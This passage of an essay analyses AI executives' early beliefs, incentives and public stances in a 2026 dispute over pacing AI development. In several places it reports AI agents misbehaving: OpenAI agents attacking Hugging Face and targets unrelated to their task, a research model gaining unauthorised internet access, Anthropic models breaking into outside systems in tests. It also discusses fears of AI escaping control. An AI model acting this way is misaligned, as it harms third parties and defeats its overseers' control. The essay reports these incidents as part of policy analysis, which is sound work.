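Altman expressed similar views in private. In May 2015 he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He added that their new lab would "aggressively support all regulation". The emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, are useful because Altman didn't write them for the public. But he had some reason to sound worried, because Musk was rich, feared AI and might fund the lab.

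By August 2015 Musk had already given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on the risks of AI, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). He had no AI developer to promote at the time. In a 2016 email he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. He had urged OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide, but OpenAI says he gave less than $45 million, Fortune (2024) reported.

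Amodei, whose record starts a little later, joined the field in 2014 and in 2016 co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. In July 2017 he was a researcher at OpenAI, which had no commercial product. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) summarised his view that the most valuable safety research also helped with present-day problems, and that researchers could pursue it like any other work in machine learning. Amodei still argues that people learn to make AI safe by building it.

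According to The Information's profile, before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team worried that the model might reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. That worry delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI by several months. The team was wrong about GPT-3, but its worry is hard to attribute to self-interest because it held up funding for the team's own employer.

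Zuckerberg disagreed with all of them. In 2016 he called Musk's fears "hysterical", according to a reporter's email to Musk's office. He thought an AI disaster was far-fetched and much less likely than widespread disease or violence. Facebook used AI in its products but wasn't selling models, so he had less reason to play down the danger than he has now. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) suggests that his current views could be a cynical cover for business interests or sincere but confused. Yank-Jacobs also describes how Zuckerberg reversed himself on policing speech when the politics changed. His statements on the danger of AI, however, are similar in 2016 and 2026.

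Less is on record about the beliefs of Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. He objected strongly to the 2023 pause letter and later explained why to an interviewer. He argued that only the signatories would have stopped and that nobody could have monitored them. He also said a long moratorium might have made things worse, because chips would have kept improving and anyone could have used them to build powerful AI once it ended. These objections concern the pause itself and don't show how dangerous he thought AI was.

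Huang's beliefs are the hardest to separate from his business. Fortune (2025) contrasted Amodei's gloom with Huang and Altman's past optimism. By 2025 Nvidia was already making its money from the AI boom, so Huang's optimism that year doesn't show what he believed before he had a financial stake.

| Person | Early evidence | Stake at the time | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2015: called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity | Had not yet founded OpenAI | Supported pacing |
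| Musk | 2015: gave $10 million for research on AI risk | Had not yet co-founded OpenAI | Supported pacing |
| Amodei | 2016: co-wrote a paper on AI accidents | Researcher without a company of his own | Proposed pacing |
| Zuckerberg | 2016: called fears of AI "hysterical" | Ran a company that used AI but didn't sell models | Rejected a coordinated slowdown |
| Hassabis | 2023: opposed a pause as unworkable | Led Google's AI lab | Google supported stricter standards |
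| Huang | 2025: known for optimism | Sold the chips | Wary of slowing development |

The founders' early beliefs about AI risk predict their positions in the September 2026 dispute better than their companies' rank does. The three who were worried in 2015 and 2016 supported pacing, while Zuckerberg, who had dismissed the danger, rejected a coordinated slowdown. Early beliefs also distinguish him from Musk, whose company ranked next to his. But the sample is only four people. If exactly one of them was going to dissent and each was equally likely to, there was a one in four chance that it would be Zuckerberg.

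Founders' early beliefs about risk explain positions on the 2023 pause letter and S.B. 1047 much less well. Musk, Altman and Amodei had all warned about AI years before, so those warnings can't explain why they or their companies split over both measures.

People can also reach the same policy from opposite beliefs. Musk wrote in 2016 that he had helped create OpenAI to keep AI's power widely distributed, because he feared what one company might do with it. Zuckerberg argued in August 2026 that the best path was to deliver superintelligence to everyone, so that people with competing interests would check one another. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) attacked this reasoning when OpenAI launched. In its parable, leaders prevent any country from monopolising nuclear weapons by sending every household instructions for building one. Wide distribution seems safer to people who mainly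 fear concentrated power than to those who mainly fear accidents and misuse.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei declined to support a pause in 2023. In July of that year, he also warned that AI could become too independent for people to control (Oreskovic, 2023).

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause "made little sense back then", because studying the weak models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two would now be valuable.

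In January 2026, Amodei (2026) criticised people who had called for extreme measures in 2023 and 2024 without enough evidence, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology*. By June he wanted binding rules. He explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real risks, so Anthropic had asked only for transparency. He now thought Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the cybersecurity risks were real, and he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, but he cautioned against getting ahead of the evidence with anything more aggressive.

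Three months later he called for pacing and gave two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's figures support the general trend. According to a summary from Fudan University, by May 2026 its Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code the company accepted into its software, up from single digits before early 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean faster research.

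Amodei's other reason was the July break-in at Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he was alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

New evidence explains Amodei's shift between the two essays better than Anthropic's rank does, because the break-in happened between them. Anthropic was narrowly ahead in August 2024, when Amodei wasn't calling for a slowdown, and it returned to the front in June 2026, when he was still advising against stronger measures. By September OpenAI had caught up, so Anthropic had no bigger lead to protect than in June.

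The timing doesn't exclude a commercial motive. A leading company might want to slow the race just as its lead disappears, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. A commercial motive is also hard to separate from Amodei's beliefs about risk, because a model that is good at AI research gives its developer an advantage and, if he is right, increases the danger. His estimate of the risk and his company's prospects would then have risen together even if he had ignored the prospects.

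### Altman's warnings and OpenAI's opposition

Altman's 2023 proposal to the Senate for a new regulator fit his early beliefs almost exactly, as he had asked for one in 2015. OpenAI's later opposition to S.B. 1047 did not fit those beliefs. The bill would have required safeguards during development and checks by outsiders, as Altman had once suggested.

OpenAI's preference for federal rules may be sincere, since Altman addressed his 2015 proposal to national governments. But in 2025 OpenAI asked Washington to block state laws without asking for the federal licence, which is harder to reconcile with his early view. Someone who still held that view would presumably have asked for both together, which OpenAI didn't do until 2026.

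Altman had been planning a public letter on regulation, but in a June 2015 email he told Musk that it would be better to get the new lab going first, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. He expected more people to support the letter by then. Waiting may have been sensible tactics, but it also meant that by the time he asked for limits, they would apply to his own lab.

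Competition could explain the gap between what Altman feared and what OpenAI did. Six months after the pause letter, its organiser Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives had carried on because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". On this account, Altman could have feared AI as much in 2024 as in 2015 while thinking that OpenAI couldn't slow down without losing ground to competitors. But a law binding every large developer would have eased that pressure, and S.B. 1047 would have bound those doing business in California.

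Alternatively, Altman may have become less worried and then more worried again. Fortune was grouping him with the optimists by 2025, and he supported pacing after his own company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. No private record from 2024 is available to show whether his views changed. His beliefs about risk explain what he asked for in 2015 and 2023 and may explain his position in 2026, but they don't explain his position in 2024 and 2025 well.

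### What the precautions cost

Developers have taken several precautions that slowed their work or reduced their sales, and some of these effects can be roughly estimated. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 1.4 points a month. If each day of lost training delays a company's later models by a day, a month of lost training sets the company back about 1.4 points. This probably overstates the loss, since staff and computers can do other useful work in the meantime.

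OpenAI paused some of its training twice. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reported that in August 2026, the month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both pauses followed incidents, and a company indifferent to catastrophe might also have stopped to repair its security, but OpenAI did give up training time.

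Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said the company needed the time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This was Anthropic's largest reported delay, and it didn't follow an incident. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the full delay carries through to the finished model, it is worth about 2 points on Epoch AI's index. By that measure, it is the largest loss of training time in this comparison, but Anthropic is the only source for both the delay and the reason.

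Anthropic also delayed sales. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. Each 1 percent of sales lost over four months would cost about $230 million at the revenue reported in August, and somewhat less at the lower revenue of the spring. Anthropic could still use the models internally, so the delay probably hurt its customer base more than its research.

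Amodei listed Mythos among nine decisions that he described as commercially costly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the decisions had substantial costs but thinks that circumstances forced Anthropic to make several of them. The list mixes different kinds of sacrifice. Strict filters against biological weapons lose some customers and directly reduce a danger. Contributing 5 percent of the company's stock, worth tens of billions of dollars, to a public benefit fund is strong evidence that Anthropic's owners will give up money, but it doesn't show that they think AI is dangerous or that they would slow down.

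Embedded evaluators take up almost no training time. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Anthropic promised outsiders permanent access to its safety practices, and it has since begun working with them. In doing so, it gives up some control over its secrets and reputation. If the evaluators are free to publish what they find, they could confirm whether delays such as the six-week postponement happened, which would make Anthropic's other claims more credible.

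Zuckerberg contrasted Meta's delay of its Muse agent with calls for a coordinated slowdown, writing that Meta "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", ABC News reported. Muse later became one of the first popular AI assistants, so Meta probably lost users by delaying it. Meta delayed a product, not the training of a more capable model. Zuckerberg also argued that AI companies face "significant liability" for harm, which would have given Meta a financial reason to wait.

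| Precaution | What prompted it | What the company gave up | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August pause | Followed the attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks of some reinforcement learning | Under 0.7 points |
| OpenAI, September pause | A model gained limited internet access | 11 days of top-level training and evaluation | About 0.5 points |
| Anthropic, pretraining delay | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | About 2 points |
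| Anthropic, Mythos delay | The model's skill at cyberattacks | Four months of general sales | Up to $230 million for each 1 percent of sales lost |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Fear of runaway self-improvement | Two weeks of the newest model's help with research | About 0.1 points per model |
| Anthropic, embedded evaluators | Part of its pacing plan | Some secrecy and staff time | Almost no lost training |
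| Meta, Muse delay | Safety and security work | Several months of users | Unknown |

By these estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up weeks, and Meta gave up months of one product. None gave up enough to lose its place among the leaders. The precautions are consistent with real concern about risk, but also with caring about safety only until it threatens the company's position.

### Fourteen days, and a promise withdrawn

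The 14-day wait is the smallest delay Anthropic accepts. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait two weeks before using it in research to make future models more capable. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make them 20 percent faster, the wait sets them back a little over two days, or seven days if it would make them twice as fast.

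The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the offer is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude would pass before AI escaped human control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that escape by 84 days. He calls this figure optimistic because it assumes no progress during the waits. If researchers keep working at the speeds in the example above, the delay would be between 14 and 42 days.

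Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to impose a longer wait on everyone, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic has adopted is between a sixth and a quarter as long. Häggström objects that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei doesn't accept that he is on such a track. He writes that good choices can make the risks very small, that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. They disagree mostly about how much danger remains if Anthropic continues carefully, and how much would disappear if it stopped alone.

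Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules linking the capability of its models to the safeguards they need, once included unilateral commitments to slow or stop if the company couldn't show that the risks were under control. Version 3 dropped those commitments. Calvin listed this among nine actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's image, along with $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility and that the spending was ordinary business. Some supporters of the new policy also argued that the old one had perverse effects, which would have grown as models improved.

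A promise to stop requires no sacrifice while models are too weak to trigger it. The sacrifice grows as models approach the limit, and keeping the promise then would reveal the most about a company's beliefs. Anthropic avoided that test by giving up the commitment. The change is consistent with a sincere view that one company stopping alone would achieve little, but the position explanation equally predicts it for a leader that would be bound while its rivals were not.

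### When beliefs follow interest

The main objection to this evidence is that people can sincerely believe what is convenient. Suppose that the heads of two trailing developers both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent before the July break-in. One judges that such an attack is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, which raises the estimate to 31 percent. The other has an expensive model in training and settles on one and a half times as likely, which gives 14 percent. In the earlier worked example, a trailing developer accepted a licence that set it back once it put the danger above about 29 percent. The first head would therefore support the licence and the second would oppose it, even though both were sincere.

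Self-interest can shape a founder's doubts about a measure even more easily than it shapes estimates of danger. Amodei and Hassabis both concluded that the pause proposed in 2023 wouldn't help. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, according to the Museum of Synthetic Voices. All three worked for companies that would have had to stop. Their arguments may still have been right, and Amodei's point about weak models is reasonable. But a founder can believe for years that the danger is frightening without accepting any limits on their company, as long as they find fault with each proposed measure.

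Amodei's confidence that developers can make AI safe is open to the same suspicion. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race in order to improve it. According to The Information's profile, Amodei has also put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. That estimate is consistent with his confidence only if he thinks people's choices can remove most of that risk. His 2017 remarks are slight evidence against the suspicion, since he already thought safety was a practical research problem before he had a company to justify.

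Anthropic at first judged a rival's accident more harshly than its own, which can be a sign of bias. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, it told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, which Calvin included on his list, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. In his September essay, he treated OpenAI's incident as a sign of serious misalignment, but he also acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic and urged every developer to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had been its own.

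Interviews are of limited help because people can deceive themselves about their reasons. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories of the pause letter about their reasons and let each one approve the account of their views, which guards against misquotation but not self-deception. People who leave a company are more informative because they keep their knowledge and lose some of their financial interest. If most of them became more worried after leaving, without learning anything new, that would suggest their jobs had kept them less worried, though many would have left because they were already worried.

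According to Fortune (2026), Amodei defended Anthropic's motives by telling critics that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier developers and help smaller competitors. The exemptions for small companies support his claim. But the rules would bind the other frontier developers equally, so Anthropic would lose little ground to its closest rivals.

Anthropic's 14-day wait could become a better test of whether belief or self-interest motivates the company. Belief will be the likelier motive if Anthropic lengthens the wait as its models contribute more to research, even though its rivals refuse to wait, and self-interest will be if it drops the experiment as soon as a competitor pulls ahead. A serious incident caused by one of Meta's own agents would be a comparable test of Zuckerberg's optimism. If he still saw no need for common rules, it would be hard to tell whether he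 was sincere. If he changed his mind to Meta's disadvantage, that would be good evidence that he had honestly held his earlier view.

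## The September 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his plan for slowing AI development, and within four days the heads of most large American AI companies had responded. This episode is the best test of the explanations for companies' stances, because no company's rank, income or leadership had time to change between the responses. But the executives only made statements, and the plan had three parts, so two executives who said they agreed with Amodei could have been agreeing with different parts.

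### The plan and the first replies

Amodei calls one step of his plan "embedded evaluators". Each frontier developer would let an outside team work inside the company, as supervisors sometimes do in banks, and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Huamani reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI has since done the same.

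Under "democratic coordination", developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Under "global coordination", democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones and try to verify that everyone complied. Amodei expects some steps to be much harder than others and doesn't insist on a strict order.

In a passage quoted by Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei also said there was a limit to how far democracies could slow down without China. If American companies slowed by more than their lead over Chinese developers, Chinese projects would overtake them. Epoch AI puts the gap between the best closed and open-weight models at four months, which is a rough guide to that lead because Chinese companies make most of the best open models. Four months is much less than the extra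 year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, so unless the lead grows, his plan can't gain that much time without China's agreement.

Musk endorsed the essay an hour after it appeared, Altman an hour and a half later, and Hassabis that evening. In their quoted replies, none of the three said how fast AI development should go. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, although Berkowitz writes that he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

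Altman's version of pacing was milder than Amodei's. He wrote that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. On this view, safety work slows a company down as a side effect, and nobody needs to limit its speed. But OpenAI had gone further a few days before Amodei's essay, when Lehane wrote that the company would support international work on when development should slow or stop.

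Musk agreed about the pace but not about who should be in charge. That summer, he had suggested that competitors review one another's new models for a week or two before release. He thought few officials understood the technology well enough to judge a model, while rivals had a strong incentive to find its faults. iNews24 reports that he was wary of a joint oversight body that would let the large developers set the industry's rules.

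Hassabis called the direction right but thought the details needed work. He had already proposed such a body, funded by the industry and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerages regulate themselves under government supervision.

### Qualified support and refusal

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but he objected to a handful of companies controlling the effort. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of developing AI safely but criticised Anthropic for encouraging people to treat its Claude models as if they were human, which he thinks makes AI more dangerous.

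According to *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026), Suleyman told CNBC on 18 September that the industry's new concern for safety was responsible and not self-interested. He included Zuckerberg among the leaders who had come to the same view, although Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown three days earlier. Suleyman's statement makes sense only if the shared view was that safety matters, which nobody in the dispute denied.

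Zuckerberg argued that customers and the threat of liability already push each company to make its models safe. He repeated the point to NBC News later that month and added that a company should take whatever time it needs when it finds a problem (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

The same report mentions a case relevant to his argument, Meta's agreement in August to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it misled consumers about its platforms' harm to children. Liability can evidently be expensive. But if the states' allegations were right, the prospect of it did not prevent the harm, and nobody could collect damages after the kind of catastrophe Amodei fears.

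Huang opposed both new laws and an industry-wide slowdown. At a conference on 15 September, he argued that companies should stop if their products are unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Amodei estimated at the same event that companies were using perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the value that existing AI could provide. If he is right, businesses could keep buying more AI, and more chips to run it, even if models stopped improving for a while. Huang would then have less to lose from a slowdown than if chips were used only for training.

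The Canadian developer Cohere also objected, in a blog post about who gets to define the rules for AI. Like Nadella and Musk, it asked who would be in control. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) places Cohere among the competitors that pushed back against the calls for regulation.

### What they wanted from governments

The companies that supported pacing agreed less about policy than their replies suggested. Pielemeier and colleagues compared the main policy statements of five developers. The positions given for xAI and Nvidia come from remarks by Musk and Huang, and Microsoft's comes from a 2023 paper that may no longer reflect its views.

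| Company | Who may block a release | Who audits | State law | China and other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new federal agency | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random | Opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal | A treaty with China to slow self-improving AI |
| OpenAI | Not addressed; an existing federal centre would test models | Independent auditors | State laws as a bridge to a national standard | Common international approaches, including on when to slow or stop |
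| Google | Nobody; developers certify their own models to a supervised industry body | Established audit firms, once a year | No explicit position | — |
| Microsoft (2023) | A licensing agency | Outside testers, as part of licensing | Its president has criticised the patchwork of rules | — |
| Meta | Nobody; the government would see models during training | Not mentioned | — | Covers only cooperation with the US government |
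| xAI | Musk doubts that officials can judge | Competitors | — | — |
| Nvidia | Nobody; no new laws | — | — | — |

Of the four companies whose leaders endorsed pacing on 12 September, only Anthropic asked for an agency that could stop a release. Its proposal would apply to Anthropic too, and would give the government a power that is not in any of the state laws Anthropic had supported.

OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests some models before release, to become the government's main testing centre. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that only the federal government has the classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers needed for this testing, but it does not address whether the centre could halt a release.

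Some of OpenAI's other requests would take time to put into practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for listing obligations, such as third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, without the prerequisites they depend on. Until there is agreement on how to conduct audits, even a company that sincerely wants them can go years without one.

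Google's plan gave companies more control. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify it to a new industry-funded organisation supervised by the government. At first, auditors would mainly check whether the company had followed its own procedures, so a company with weak procedures could pass by following them.

Meta rejected review before release and instead proposed that companies give the government partly trained models, along with technical staff. Officials would see models earlier than in a review of finished ones, but they would have no power to stop them. Zuckerberg warned that the US could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month, though Meta had held back its Muse agent for more than a month.

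The sharpest division over foreign policy was between Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic wanted a treaty with China modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks in which the US and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. Zuckerberg did not discuss whether or how countries should cooperate. A company gives up little by supporting a treaty that is still a distant prospect, so this difference is better evidence of how the two leaders see the race than of what either company would give up.

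### Scoring the explanations

The position explanation's predictions depend on how a coordinated slowdown would affect the companies' ranking. Amodei's aim of gaining time without giving up commercial advantage suggests that every company would slow by about the same amount and keep its place. If so, the position explanation predicts that leaders support the plan and trailing developers oppose it. The business-model explanation predicts opposition from companies that sell chips or rent out computing, because slower training would reduce demand. The belief explanation predicts support from people who expressed fear of AI before they had a company to protect.

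| Company | Stance on a coordinated slowdown | Position | Business model | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it | Fits: joint first | Unclear: delays products but saves training costs | Fits |
| OpenAI | Supported it | Fits: joint first | Unclear, for the same reasons | Fits |
| Google | Supported it | Misfit: fifth | Misfit: rents out computing | Unclear: little early evidence |
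| xAI | Supported it | Misfit: fourth | Misfit: its owner rents out computing | Fits |
| Meta | Rejected it | Fits: third | Unclear | Fits |
| Microsoft | Gave qualified support | No prediction | Partial misfit: rents out computing | Unclear: little early evidence |
| Nvidia | Rejected it | No prediction | Fits: sells chips | Unclear: no evidence from before the boom |
| Cohere | Objected to the calls for regulation | Fits weakly: a smaller developer | Unclear | Unclear |

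Market position correctly predicts the stances of three of the five ranked developers. If the slowdown would instead have let trailing companies catch up, it correctly predicts only those of Google and xAI. Companies may have expected different effects, but an analyst who chooses the effect separately for each company can make market position fit all five.

Market position explains Google's support for a slowdown less well than xAI's. xAI may have been falling behind, but Google was within two months of releasing several Gemini 4 models and had reason to want the race to continue. iNews24 reports that Google had talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about shared safety measures, so it may have supported a slowdown because it expected to help write the rules.

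Business model clearly explains Nvidia's position but little else. Meta's position is unclear partly because Zuckerberg wrote in his reply that the company was devoting a significant majority of its computing power to serving people, not to racing toward AI that improves itself. If so, limits on self-improving AI would have burdened Meta's rivals more than Meta, and self-interest should have made him more willing to accept them. Either he overstated the difference or he objected to the limits for another reason.

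No case clearly contradicts belief as an explanation, but half the table's cells for belief are blank. The explanation also looks weaker over a longer period, because Musk and Altman had feared AI for a decade but did not press for a slowdown in 2025. Fear alone may not show what a company will support, either. Microsoft's Suleyman called control of superhuman AI an immense challenge, but the company stopped short of accepting Amodei's coordination plan.

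### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, denied that the companies were acting out of fear at all. According to Olson (2026) in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could lock in their lead. On the evening of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

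The dare is a reasonable test of how much a company will sacrifice, but failing it would not prove capture, because a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to go first. According to iNews24, Sacks's answer was that companies that consider superintelligence dangerous could simply agree among themselves not to build it. By the end of that week, four customers had sued over an alleged agreement that was much more limited.

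The usual theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who in 1971 described established companies seeking strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. Alex Tabarrok, an economist who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, argued that this model does not apply to the AI companies. His co-author Cowen (2026) agrees in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*. The September proposals differ from Stigler's case in at least one important way, because limits on frontier models would restrict the established companies most, while a newcomer working with weaker models could keep developing them and catch up.

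The newspaper columnist Timothy Carney also rejects the word "capture", but draws a harsher conclusion. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that large companies don't need to capture rules they created themselves. California's S.B. 53 partly supports his view, because it resembled Anthropic's 2024 proposal in several respects. But knowing who drafted a rule isn't enough to tell whether it serves the public, and experts on a technology often work for the companies that make it.

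Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he objects to Amodei's role, asking why the industry should regulate itself when Amodei's own company is winning that race. This objection doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, because even a sincere chief executive could design rules that happen to suit his company and would be less likely than an outsider to notice.

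### Cowen's theory of rivalry

Cowen thinks the founders are both sincere and self-interested. Drawing on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, he argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk each distrust the others with very powerful AI, that each believes the world would be best off if his own company won, and that all three worry about safety but even more about losing.

Cowen's founders have a low W in the decision rule used earlier because they place little value on a future in which a rival wins, and this makes them very sensitive to anything that changes their odds. The leader in the worked example values winning at 100, has a 70 percent chance of it, would lose 5 by complying with restraint, and thinks restraint would cut the danger from 20 to 10 percent. If a rival's victory is worth 80 to this leader, it will accept restraint that lowers its chance of winning by up to 24 percentage points.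 The limit falls to about 6 points if a rival's victory is worth 40, and to about 2 if it is worth nothing. In that last case, the leader expects 56 (0.80 × 70) without restraint and about the same (0.90 × 67.8 − 5) with it.

Cowen's theory therefore predicts that the founders will easily agree on the principle of slowing down but fight over any detail that might shift the ranking. The September replies fit this prediction. Musk praised the essay within an hour but distrusted a body that his rivals might lead. The theory doesn't obviously cover Zuckerberg, who wanted his company to win but didn't express the same fear.

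Cowen recommends ignoring the talk and watching how much the companies spend on computing, which he says was still growing rapidly. This spending is evidence against the idea that the leaders expected an early slowdown, but it is less decisive than he suggests because companies use the same chips to train new models, serve customers and run safety tests. A breakdown of how each company divided its computing among these uses would be more informative than the total.

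### Costs, share offerings and lobbying

A slowdown could also save the developers money. iNews24, citing The Wall Street Journal, explains that companies would spend less on training while still earning from the models they had already released. For example, a developer with $60 billion in annual sales and $30 billion in training costs would save $15 billion by halving its training. Ignoring the cost of serving customers, that would cover a loss of up to a quarter of its sales. Amodei's estimate that customers use only a small part of what current AI can do makes a larger loss less likely. But if saving money were the main motive, the companies should have been cutting their computing plans, and Cowen saw them expanding those plans instead.

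Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing. Olson reports that observers expected it to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Lower costs and a longer lead might make the shares more attractive, but slower growth would reduce their appeal. World markets dipped on the Monday after the essay, which suggests that investors on the whole expected a slowdown to hurt. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thought that Amodei was sincere and that his proposals would also help his business in the long term.

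Altman presented OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 as evidence of caution, saying the company had too much safety work to do. But as iNews24 points out, The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already considering a delay because of its valuation. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors by the end of September, so the delay didn't leave it short of money. The postponement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was putting safety before profit.

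In the first half of 2026 OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying the federal government, about twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about three times as much. The Financial Times, which iNews24 cites for these figures, concluded that the companies wanted to prevent excessive regulation and to influence the rules. Both sums are small for companies of this size. At the revenue reported in August, Anthropic took in $3.53 million in less than half an hour. Higher spending also fits every explanation of the companies' positions, because a company that fears catastrophe will lobby for the rules it thinks necessary.

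### What policy experts meant by capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examined the argument over capture earlier and more carefully, using interviews with 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the US, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, they were asked what regulation should achieve and what the industry wanted. They were then shown a table of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories.

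Wei and colleagues use "capture" only when industry influence leads to a policy that goes against the public interest, whether it is too weak or too strict.

Most of the experts feared weak regulation, or none, more than rules that would shut out competitors. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One argued that developers were not trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. Another thought that such barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

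In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting (steering officials toward particular problems and solutions) as an important form of influence. Thirteen named direct advocacy, and ten named influence through academic research. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence the companies had.

By the study's definition, nobody could establish Sacks's charge of capture in September 2026, because the proposals had not yet produced a policy to judge. Wei and colleagues warn against making the accusation too early, and they question its sincerity when it comes from companies that benefit from making it. But the study's evidence on agenda-setting strengthens the charge. Amodei's essay set the agenda very effectively, and within days executives across the industry were discussing embedded evaluators, which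 Anthropic had promised to adopt and wanted governments to require of its rivals. A former congressional staffer had described this tactic to the researchers, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that it avoids new costs and its competitors have to catch up.

The definition also applies to the other side. It would be capture if Huang and Zuckerberg persuaded the government to leave safety to the market and the public suffered as a result.

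Some of the findings are out of date. By 2026 Anthropic's revenue was so large that it was no longer plausible to argue that developers had no business worth protecting. The researchers also found interviewees partly through people they knew and excluded anyone then working for a developer, so the counts reflect these outsiders' concerns, not how often companies used each method.

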